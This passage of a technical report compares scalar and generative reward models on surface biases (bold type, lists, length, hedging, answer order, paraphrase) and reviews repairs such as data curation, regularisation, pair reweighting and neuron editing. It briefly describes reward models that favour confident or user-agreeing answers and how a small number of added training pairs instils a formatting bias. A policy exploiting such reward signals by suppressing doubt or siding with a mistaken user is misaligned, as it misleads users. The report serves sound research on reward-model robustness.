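| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
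| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Generative | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 85.0 |

Responses with bold type win more than half the time with all five models. For the other features, the scalar models differ from one another and often have win rates below 50%, while the two generative models have win rates above 50% for every feature in the table. Averaged over the six features, the win rates lie 19 to 24 points away from 50% for the scalar models, 35 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 37 for Skywork-Critic. If a written verdict protected against surface cues, one would expect the generative models' win rates to be closer to 50% than those of the scalar models.

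Zhang and colleagues' result conflicts with the RM-Bench results less than it seems to. The answers in each of their pairs have the same content and differ only in formatting, so the win rate measures how often a model picks bold type, not how much weight it gives bold type relative to content. A judge could pick the bold version nearly every time when the content is equal and still reject a bold answer that contains an error. The larger, 70B version of Skywork-Critic beats most scalar models on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, which fits that reading, although Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller version.

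Treating one bias in a reward model can leave another in place or make it worse. OffsetBias's developers trained an existing model, FsfairX, further on data meant to remove several biases. The model's preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

Very little data can teach a reward model to prefer lists or bold type. Zhang and colleagues took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, removed those containing either feature, and trained a reward model on a Llama 3 8B backbone. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers were identical except that only the chosen one had the feature. With no added pairs, the model picked the version with a list 51.0% of the time. This rose to 71.5% with 0.14% of such pairs added, and to 77.5% with 0.70%. For bold type, the rate rose from 57.5% to 61.0% at 0.14%, and to 88.0% at 0.70%. The full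 set had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is no more than about 500.

The experiment did not include a generative judge. A direct-verdict model learns from the same labels through nearly the same loss, so there is little reason to expect it to be immune to the bias. A judge that reasons first might be immune if it recognised that the two answers have the same content, but training would also reward it for agreeing with the biased label.

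### Tone

Scalar models strongly prefer answers that sound certain. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. None of the five models they tested did this reliably. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 9 to 31 points, averaging 23.

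The models mostly penalized hedging even when they could not tell that the answer was right, where a penalty is harder to justify. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Skywork's Llama model preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it got wrong. Between two wrong answers on GSM8K, it picked the hedged one only 0.7% of the time. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded for not expressing doubt.

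The team also tested agreement with the user. They took questions that each model answered correctly and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Skywork's 8B Qwen3 model then sided with the user least often, in 24% of cases, and the DeBERTa model most often, in 63%. AllenAI's model did so in 58%. The test covers only a narrow form of sycophancy, since the answers agreed with the user without praising them.

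Evidence on tone in generative reward models is limited. The last two columns of the formatting table cover two generative models, with 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic chose the version with exclamation marks about 80% of the time and the one with an affirmative tone 85% to 89% of the time. The scalar models mostly chose the plainer version. On this evidence, generative models are more easily swayed by a cheerful tone. But neither is a reasoning reward model like RM-R1 or BR-RM. The test also doesn't cover flattery, hedging or agreement with a mistaken user, so whether reasoning helps against those remains open.

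### Wording and the style of particular models

Other tests change the wording of a pair and check whether the model's judgement survives. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, applied ten such changes to RM-Bench and audited 26 reward models. For each pair they computed the model's confidence that the better answer wins, using the Bradley–Terry formula, before the change ($M_i$) and after it ($M'_i$). The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops:

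$$\hat{e}=\frac{\text{mean}(M_i-M'_i)}{\text{sd}(M_i-M'_i)}$$

If confidence falls by 0.05 on average and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.15, the effect size is 0.33. A negative value means that confidence rose. The table shows results for four changes on the chat pairs. Asterisks mark the drops in the generative models that the paper found statistically significant.

| Change to the answers | Scalar, median of 21 | Scalar models with a significant drop | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-8B |
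|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer version | −0.04 | 2 of 21 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21* |
| Markdown structure | 0.04 | 6 of 21 | 0.31* | 0.08 | 0.17* |
| Synonyms | 0.33 | 17 of 21 | −0.22 | 0.26* | 0.11* |
| Translation | 0.47 | 18 of 21 | 0.23* | 0.24* | 0.14* |

These effects measure instability, because the paper defines them by changing both answers in a pair. The length and markdown rows therefore don't contradict the steady preferences that Fein's and Zhang's teams found.

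Synonyms and translation affect scalar models most. The three generative models lose less confidence under translation than the typical scalar model but more under markdown, though for Llama 3.1 70B the difference is small. Size may explain part of the difference on wording changes, since two of the generative models have 70 billion parameters or more, while most of the scalar models have 7 or 8 billion. Three of the larger scalar models, Starling-RM-34B and two Skywork models on a 27B Gemma backbone, showed no significant drop in any row, but the 20B InternLM2 model showed at least one, so larger models don't always resist these changes.

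The generative side of this audit has other weaknesses. Its three judges were general-purpose models, not trained as reward models, and Zang and colleagues explicitly prompted them to ignore style, formatting, language, length and order. The team asked for a short explanation before the verdict and took the score from the verdict token's probability. The RRC paper found that this probability tends to collapse once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits continuous scores better than a judge's discrete choices.

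The results for trained generative judges are less favourable. In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar models and three generative ones (two Skywork-Critic models and the Self-taught evaluator) on pairs altered in 28 ways. They took the generative models' verdicts from the probabilities of "A" and "B". Accuracy dropped by similar amounts in both kinds of model, whether small or large. High accuracy on the original pairs didn't predict high accuracy on the altered ones, and the scalar model that had been most accurate lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

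In a scalar model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing lowered performance on ordinary chat pairs by 5.0 points, while the other changes lowered it by 15.9 on average. Many of those other changes, such as the added quotation marks, would rarely appear in a reward model's training data. In the Reward Auditor results, appending a random web link to the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 12 of the 21 scalar models and one of the three generative ones.

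Reading both answers together doesn't prevent this brittleness either. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports that an ordinary pairwise model on a 9B Gemma backbone scored 80.6% on RewardBench but 60.0% on a reconstruction of reWordBench.

Fein and colleagues also found that scalar models respond to the writing style of particular language models. To measure this, they asked how natural an answer looks to one language model compared with how natural it looks to others. If $s_m(y\mid x)$ is the log-probability that model $m$ gives the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, the measure is

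$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x)$$

Subtracting the median removes what all models share, such as the predictability of common phrases. A high value means the answer reads like something model $m$ in particular would write.

The team computed this measure for ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 4,800 answers and compared it with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the ten. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of how much variation in score rankings is associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% for those stronger pairings. A policy from a favoured family could therefore start with an advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers. But quality may also differ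 between model families, and the measure can't fully separate style from quality. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which language models used as judges favoured their own writing, so generative judges probably have this problem too.

### Position

Pairwise judging can improve accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* compares pairwise models with Bradley–Terry models that use the same backbones and training data. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard pairs, where the wrong answer is often attractive, the ordinary pairwise model scored higher than the Bradley–Terry model on Gemma-2-9B (63.6% vs. 58.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (52.9% vs. 46.3%), but lower on the smaller Gemma-2-2B (33.3% vs. 38.3%).

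Generative reward models are also prone to position bias, meaning their verdict can depend on the order of the two answers. Fein and colleagues say this bias is well studied in language models generally, but clean figures for trained reward models are hard to find. Neither reWordBench's 28 changes nor Reward Auditor's ten include swapping the two answers, so these tests don't show how often it happens in generative reward models.

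A simple model shows what GRAM's remedy, judging the pair in both orders and averaging, can repair. Let $q$ be how much better a new answer is than a reference answer, measured in logits, and let $b$ be a fixed bonus for whichever answer comes first. The new answer wins with probability $\sigma(q+b)$ when it is first and $\sigma(q-b)$ when it is second. Averaging gives

$$\bar{P}=\frac{\sigma(q+b)+\sigma(q-b)}{2}$$

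The average of the judge's probabilities over the two orders is above one half exactly when $q$ is positive, however large the bonus $b$ for coming first. Suppose $q=0.5$ and $b=2$. The judge gives the new answer a 92% chance when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which correctly favours the new answer but is closer to 50% than the 62% it would get without the bonus. Averaging the two logit gaps instead, 2.5 and −1.5, recovers $q=0.5$ exactly.

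Swapping the order of the answers works less well when the judge gives only a verdict. In the same example, it would probably pick whichever answer came first both times, and the two verdicts would cancel. This would show that the judge is unreliable on this pair, but not which answer is better. The problem matters most for reasoning judges, whose verdict probabilities carry little information, so they need several verdicts in each order to estimate a margin.

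Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't remove length or formatting bias. If the judge adds a bonus $\ell$ for the longer answer, that bonus moves with the answer, and the averaged gap becomes $q+\ell$. Even a position bonus cancels exactly only if it is the same in both orders.

A developer can avoid the order problem by having the generative model rate each answer separately, but coarse ratings then cause ties. Huang and colleagues had several language models either choose the best answer directly or score each one in turn. When scoring answers separately, GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and GPT-4o from 60.9% to 41.1%, partly because the benchmark counts a tie between the right answer and a wrong one as a failure.

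Scalar models are also sensitive to the order of options within a prompt. Fein and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option among positions A to D. On GSM8K questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 7.6 to 17.2 points for the newer models and 27.7 for the DeBERTa model. On MMLU, it was 0.8 to 5.3 points for the newer models. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, the newer models tended to be more accurate if the correct one came first, by as much as 24 points for Skywork's Llama model on maths. Judging answers one at a time does not remove this effect, because the order of the options is part of the question.

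## Do the gains hold across subject domains?

The effect of a surface cue depends partly on how hard it is to judge an answer's content, which varies by subject. On RM-Bench, most of the generative models' lead comes from maths and code. The table gives accuracy by domain, averaged over Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, from results Wu and colleagues compiled.

| Model | Kind | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety |
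|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 65.6 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 94.8 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Scalar | 59.8 | 59.4 | 71.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Generative, no long reasoning | 67.5 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 91.7 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-7B | Reasoning | 83.9 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 85.3 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 92.6 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 93.7 |
| Wu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B | Direct verdict | 75.7 | 64.9 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
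| The same Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 89.4 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 94.5 |

BR-RM leads INF-ORM by 27 points in maths, 23 in code and 11 in chat, and trails it by 1 in safety. Maths and code, where a judge can work out the answer itself and compare the responses with it, account for five sixths of its lead in the overall average. The 7B RM-R1 model's results are more uneven. It beats INF-ORM by 18 points in maths but does slightly worse in code and chat and 9.5 points worse in safety, so long reasoning can help a great deal in one subject without helping elsewhere.

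These gains could come from resisting style or from solving problems better, and the domain averages don't separate the two. Resistance to style should show most clearly in chat, where wrong answers have their largest length advantage. But reasoning barely raised the chat accuracy of Wu and colleagues' 8B model. Without reasoning, that model judged 82.7% of chat pairs correctly, more than BR-RM did with reasoning.

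The table also omits the strongest scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, because Wu and colleagues report only its overall average of 82.6%. Even if it scored 100% in safety, that average would require at least 76.8% across maths, code and chat, compared with 62.9% for INF-ORM and 83.2% for BR-RM. A scalar model can therefore close much of the gap with BR-RM in these domains without generating any text.

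### Questions with a checkable answer

Wu and colleagues also compared the same weights with and without reasoning across JudgeBench's domains. With reasoning, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 77.6% on logic and reasoning problems, from 67.9% to 81.0% on coding and from 78.4% to 82.1% on maths. On knowledge questions, its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 61.9%, and the 4B model's fell from 63.6% to 58.0%. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, and it may lead the model to abandon a correct first guess.

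Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a wider test of checkable questions in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They built scalar and generative verifiers on the same backbones. Verifiers are reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. The training and test questions came from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam covering 14 fields, including law, health and physics. A language model wrote many solutions to each question, the verifier scored each one, and the team checked whether the highest-scoring solution was right.

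The team trained two versions of each design, one to judge the whole solution and one to judge it step by step. The scalar verifiers learned from right-or-wrong labels instead of preference pairs. The generative verifiers wrote out ten checks, and their score was the average probability of "Yes" at the end of each.

The generative verifier that judged whole solutions did best overall and did not fall notably behind the others in any of the 14 fields. The pattern held for solutions from five models, on three backbones, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions from other datasets, both generative verifiers clearly beat both scalar ones. Lee and colleagues ran those last two tests on solutions from only two of the five models, because the others' results were worse than random guessing.

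The generative verifiers also depended less on having training data from every field. When trained and tested on a single field, the scalar verifiers lost much of their accuracy, while the generative ones lost little and sometimes improved. This matters most to developers in specialised fields, who may have few labelled examples.

The study gives only limited evidence about the effect of output format. The generative verifiers learned from checks written by a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The scalar verifiers never saw these checks, so the generative side had more information to learn from, as with the HelpSteer3 explanations. The candidates for each question also came from one model at a time and included a single correct option, so the study measures how well the verifiers recognise a correct solution and hardly tests the effect of style.

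The generative verifier that judged step by step was the worst of the four in the multi-domain tests, below both scalar ones. Such a verifier rejects a solution as soon as it finds a faulty step, so longer solutions are more likely to be rejected by mistake. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, a correct solution passes about 86% of the time with 5 steps ($0.97^5$) but only 54% of the time with 20 ($0.97^{20}$). A policy trained on such scores would learn to write fewer steps, even when the solution needed more.

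Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors, a step-by-step verifier's expected squared error in the log of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a verifier that judges the whole solution stays below a fixed limit. The results across fields are consistent with this. As the average number of steps rose, the generative step-by-step verifier's advantage over a majority vote among the solutions shrank (a correlation of −0.61), while the whole-solution version's advantage grew (0.40).

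The training data made the problem worse. The team kept a written check only if it agreed with the labels, which removed long solutions disproportionately because they have more step labels to match. This left 94,156 training examples for the step-by-step verifier and 171,780 for the other. Writing out a judgement therefore doesn't protect a reward model from length effects introduced by the scoring rule or the training data.

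### Long answers

Long-form RewardBench, which includes the hidden-error test of long answers, covers maths and four domains where no one can check an answer by calculation: open questions, questions about supplied documents, chat requests and writing tasks. Huang and colleagues collected answers of at least 200 tokens in each domain. The five subsets add up to 1,584 items, although the paper gives a total of 1,816.

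Outside maths, language models labelled the answers. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the answers against them. The team then paired one chosen answer with three lower-scoring ones, and kept the item only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the chosen answer was better than all three. In maths, the labels came from an automatic check of the final answer.

The table compares the best of 16 scalar models with the best of 6 generative ones in each subset, and shows how much longer the chosen answers are on average. The generative models were general-purpose systems that picked the best answer from all the candidates at once. The first two rows leave out two Skywork-Reward-V2 models because the paper may have swapped their figures. Those two score far higher on open questions than on document questions, while every other model does the reverse.

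| Subset | Best scalar | Best generative | Extra length of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 61.1 | 58.0 | 44% |
| Questions about documents | 77.5 | 71.9 | 55% |
| Chat | 81.2 | 80.5 | 33% |
| Writing | 83.1 | 79.4 | 33% |
| Maths | 78.7 | 90.2 | 5% |

Scalar models lead in all four subjective subsets, but by less than 6 points, and the best of 16 scalar models has an advantage over the best of 6 generative ones. The chosen answers in those subsets are also much longer, so a reward model that favours length would do well on them. Huang and colleagues argue that longer answers to such requests often do contain more useful information. That may be true, but the benchmark can't distinguish a model that recognises the information from one that favours length.

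In maths, where length is a weak clue to the correct answer, generative models lead by 11.5 points. That lead depends on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 90.2%. The other five generative models scored between 70% and 80%, about the same as the scalar models, most of which scored around 70%. Maths items also have only two candidates, so random guessing would score 50%, compared with 25% on the other subsets, which have four.

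As a judge, GPT-4o had the lowest overall score of the 22 models, 60.9%, even though it wrote the labels. On open questions, it picked the answer it had labelled as better only 46.5% of the time. It evidently prefers different answers when it scores against written criteria than when it picks a winner directly, so these labels are a rough standard for either kind of reward model.

Rating answers one at a time lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o by about 20 points each, and those of some other generative models by more. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8% overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 69.0% to 29.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 9.3% on open questions, well below chance, because ties count as failures. Claude Opus 4 may be an exception, but its reported overall score of 58.9% is lower than its score in every subset, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

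Models trained specifically as judges were no more reliable. When asked to pick from four answers, Skywork-Critic's 8B model gave an unusable reply 68.8% of the time and the 32B RISE-Judge did so 23.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that such judges have overfitted to comparing two answers. Most of the reasoning judges in the RM-Bench rankings were also trained on pairs, but this benchmark includes none of them.

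### When the user asks for a style

So far, this report has mostly treated style as a distraction, but users often ask for a particular style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models take such requests into account. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, seven language models supplied four answers that differ widely in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate request to fit each answer. For a task asking what armed robbery is, a terse, formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, and a chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

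Each answer is the best one for its own request and a wrong choice for the other three. The benchmark is a useful complement to RM-Bench because a fixed preference for any style does no better than guessing. A model that always ranked the four answers in the same order would win three, two, one and none of its three comparisons as each answer in turn became the right one, which averages exactly 50%.

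Zhou and Li evaluated 24 model configurations. The table shows pairwise accuracy for the best scalar model and three of the generative ones.

| Model | How it judges | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four answers | 72.2 | 65.6 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probability of "Yes" | 71.3 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
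| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rates each answer out of ten | 59.3 | 43.0 | 47.1 | 60.7 | 52.5 |

The best scalar model reached 69.97%, only 0.2 points ahead of the best generative one. The generative models in the table all score lowest in writing, while the scalar model scores lowest in reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that length explains the low writing scores, since writing answers average 1,454 tokens, the most of any domain. Ties probably lower these scores too, because a rating out of ten gives many long stories the same score and this benchmark counts a tie as an error. This is how DeepSeek-V3.2 can score below 50%.

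Every generative model in the study is a general-purpose language model prompted to judge. None was trained as a reward model, whereas the Skywork model was trained on 20 million annotations. The two Qwen3-8B rows are a useful comparison because they share a backbone. The trained scalar model led the untrained judge by 2.8 points on average and 4.9 in writing. The untrained 8B judge still beat an older trained scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 64.7%. The results don't show how a trained reasoning judge such as RM-R1 or BR-RM would do.

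Scalar models also ranked answers more consistently. Zhou and Li paraphrased each request twice and counted how often a model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions. The Skywork model did so for 58.0% of request groups and Qwen3-235B for 16.3%. Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before asking Qwen3-235B to rank them, so position bias may account for some of its inconsistency.

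*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) does test trained reasoning judges on creative writing. It uses 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. After an automatic screen removed texts with serious errors, trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. Because people supplied the labels, the test avoids the circularity of the other writing tests.

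Four scalar models averaged 52.7% across English and Chinese, barely better than chance. The abstract compares this with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that figure is the English score of one model, the 7B RM-R1 built on Qwen 2.5. The three RM-R1 models in the test averaged 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese, leads of about 15 and 9 points over the scalar models. Without the strongest RM-R1 model, the leads shrink to about 7 and 3 points. A scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, matched the 14B RM-R1 in English (62.6% against 62.5%).

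The scalar average is also uncertain. Two scalar models, a 7B maths model and a 27B general one, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Although the team removed pairs with large length differences, the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so length is not fully controlled.

Even so, training seems to matter more here than the ability to write a judgement. Fourteen general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking, averaged 53.9% on the same pairs. Among generative judges, the advantage in writing is therefore limited to particular trained ones.

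### Everyday requests and safety

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of ordinary requests. It has 37 scenarios that test helpfulness, such as translation, role play and summarising, and 12 that test harmlessness, such as privacy, weapons and self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo scored answers from 14 models, and the team paired answers with different scores. In a sample of 200 pairs, the resulting labels matched human judgements 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

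On pairwise comparisons, the best generative model beat the best scalar model by about 2 points. For helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8% and the scalar Eurus-RM-7B scored 81.8%. For harmlessness, GPT-4o scored 81.4% and the scalar Starling-RM-34B scored 79.5%. All but two of the generative models were again general-purpose models that the team prompted to act as judges.

A model that favors longer answers would score higher on helpfulness and slightly lower on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into five length bands. In the helpfulness pairs, the chosen answer was in a longer band than the rejected one 3,990 times and in a shorter band 1,571 times. In the harmlessness pairs, it was in a longer band 2,063 times and in a shorter one 2,464 times.

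Zhou and colleagues report that scores fell for both kinds of model on the harder task of ranking the best answer above two to five worse ones. The falls were larger for generative models, especially on harmlessness. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 66.1% on pairs to 29.9%. Some generative models gave a neutral verdict when asked to compare answers to a harmful request, which the team attributes to the models' safety policies. A scalar model always returns a number, so it can't refuse in this way.

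Accuracy on harmlessness also varied widely by scenario, even for the leading models. In scenarios involving sexual content or crimes, some models judged more than 70% of cases correctly while others did worse than chance, and every model was weak on privacy and intellectual property. Models score above 90% on safety in RM-Bench largely by distinguishing refusals from replies. RMB also tests whether they can pick the better of two harmless answers, and neither kind of reward model does that reliably.

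## Can a scalar model be made as robust without generating text?

The main evidence that a scalar model can resist style without generating text comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They trained eight scalar models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the standard Bradley–Terry loss. They changed the preference data but not the model design. If the output layer caused the weakness of scalar models, better data should help only a little.

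### How the Skywork team curated its data

The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, curated them in two stages, and trained the models on 26 million of them (*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports 20 million).

The first stage ran for eight rounds. Annotators checked pairs against a guideline written for each pair, using search engines and language models. In each round, the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones and added eight new pairs similar to each one it misjudged. A pair that the model judged correctly with probability $p$ added $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, so a correct judgment at 75% confidence added two. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. Fewer than 20 annotators checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months,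 or roughly 100,000 pairs in total.

The second stage used no people. The team trained one reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a new pair only if its label agreed with that model and with either the best first-stage model or the language models. People agreed with 86% of the labels in a random sample of the pairs that passed.

The human checks mattered far more than the volume of data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement. Labels from language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while labels from annotators with guidelines and tools raised it by 3.2. When the team repeated the eight rounds without human labels, the score levelled off at 74 to 75, compared to 83 with them. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets combined averaged 70.2% on RM-Bench, and one trained on a set of Chatbot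 Arena votes averaged 55.6%.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also describe an early experiment that suggests why reward models learn style from mixed data. When they combined pairs with opposite preferences, the models tended to pick up cues such as plain-text formatting. Contradictory labels about content cancel out, leaving any formatting pattern the pairs share. The team did not study this in depth.

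### Scores on RM-Bench

| Scalar model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for comparison | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 81.6 | 24.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 10.5 |

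The Llama version has a higher average score than any generative model in the RM-Bench rankings. Its training data seem to have improved its ability to detect errors more than they reduced its preference for style. Its odds of a correct verdict fall from 19 to 1 on Normal pairs to 6.4 to 1 on Hard ones, a factor of 3.0. Style still lowers its accuracy a lot, but from a starting point of 95%. INF-ORM's odds fall by a factor of 3.4, based on the same paper's figures.

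The backbone also matters more than one would expect. With the same data, a Qwen2.5 7B model averages 79.6% and a Gemma 2 9B model 86.1%, and the averages for all four backbones of 7 to 9 billion parameters span 13 points. Nobody has explained why Llama 3.1 8B does so much better than Qwen3-8B. One possible explanation is overlap between the training data and the test. The team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a wider search of prompts and answers found no further copies, but a reworded version of a test problem could still have passed both checks.

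### Changing the training objective

Few developers can curate 26 million pairs, so several groups have looked for cheaper repairs. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a term to the loss. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers apart, and the team found that the sizes of those hidden states then vary more and more. They think this makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar text. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises a batch $B$ of preference pairs whose scores don't average zero:

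$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,c})+r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big]\right)^2$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't constrain their average. The new term keeps that average near zero. Hong and colleagues say that the term also restrains individual extreme scores. The formula as printed doesn't do that directly, because scores of +10 and −10 in one batch cancel and incur no penalty. The gradient they give is for a penalty on the square of each score, so how the term works is less certain than the results.

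On a Llama 3.1 8B backbone, the strongest setting ($\lambda=0.01$) raised Hard accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7%. Easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the average stayed at 70%. The unregularised model was Skywork's published checkpoint, so small differences in training may contribute to these changes.

The team then used a milder version ($\lambda=0.001$, which scored 52.1% on Hard pairs) to train a 1.5B policy. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 averaged 1,337 characters, against 2,180 for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 2,247 before reinforcement learning. Its length-adjusted win rate was 9.02%, against 8.41%. Hong and colleagues report this as a 7% gain, but that is relative and the absolute gain is 0.6 points, so the shorter answers are the clearer result.

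Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, change the objective in another way. They train a small decoder to reconstruct the prompt from an answer, on the theory that padding and flattery carry no information about the question, and feed its error into the Bradley–Terry loss. The decoder's error favored an original answer over a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time but didn't distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, but that benchmark doesn't control for style.

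### Reweighting the preference pairs

The *Patterning in Practice* experiment of September 2026, which shrank a scalar model's style gap from 45.2 points to 17.0, kept the existing preference pairs and changed how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary scalar model on a Gemma 2 9B backbone and sampled many slightly altered copies of it. For each copy they recorded the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If the copies that fit a training pair well also tend to do well on Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The measure of this link is the pair's susceptibility:

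$$\chi_z(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_z-L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on one benchmark split, $\ell_z$ is the loss on training pair $z$, and $L$ is the average training loss. The team next chose a target, which was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses, and solved for the weights that should produce it:

$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j$$

The vector $d\mu$ is the target, $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, and $\alpha$, set to 250, controls the strength. A pair with a value of −0.002 in the brackets gets a weight of 0.5. A value of −0.006 gives a weight of −0.5, so the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used a weight of 0.5. They swapped the answers in 5.3% of the 74,508 pairs.

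Hard accuracy in chat rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but in code it barely changed (29.1% to 29.4%). The model judged only 52.2% of Normal code pairs correctly, so it had little ability to find errors in code, and weakening its style preference could not help much.

Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the team could also trace the drop in performance on harmless prompts that sound alarming. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, which removed much of the training signal that favored helpful answers over refusals. Resetting those weights to 1 reversed about two thirds of the drop and kept the gain on Hard pairs. A finer target, with a separate loss for each domain, avoided most of the problem. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the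 average by 1.7, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

The team used RM-Bench both as the target for the weights and as the test, so the Hard gain partly reflects how well the weights fit that benchmark. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

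### Correcting the score afterwards

A third kind of repair leaves training alone and edits the network while it scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, from April 2026, first finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of its five surface cues, such as length or bold markers. When the model scores an answer, the method replaces those neurons' activity with a fixed value, their median over 500 RewardBench items. If $m$ stands for the activity of the selected neurons and $m^*$ for the medians, the comparison becomes

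$$r(x,y_1;\,m^*)-r(x,y_2;\,m^*)$$

Editing chosen neurons in a scalar model gives an estimate of how two answers would compare if they had the same length, the same amount of bold type and so on. This works only if those neurons carry the cue and little else. The method edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2B scalar model, and less than 0.1% in FsfairX, which has a Llama 3 8B backbone.

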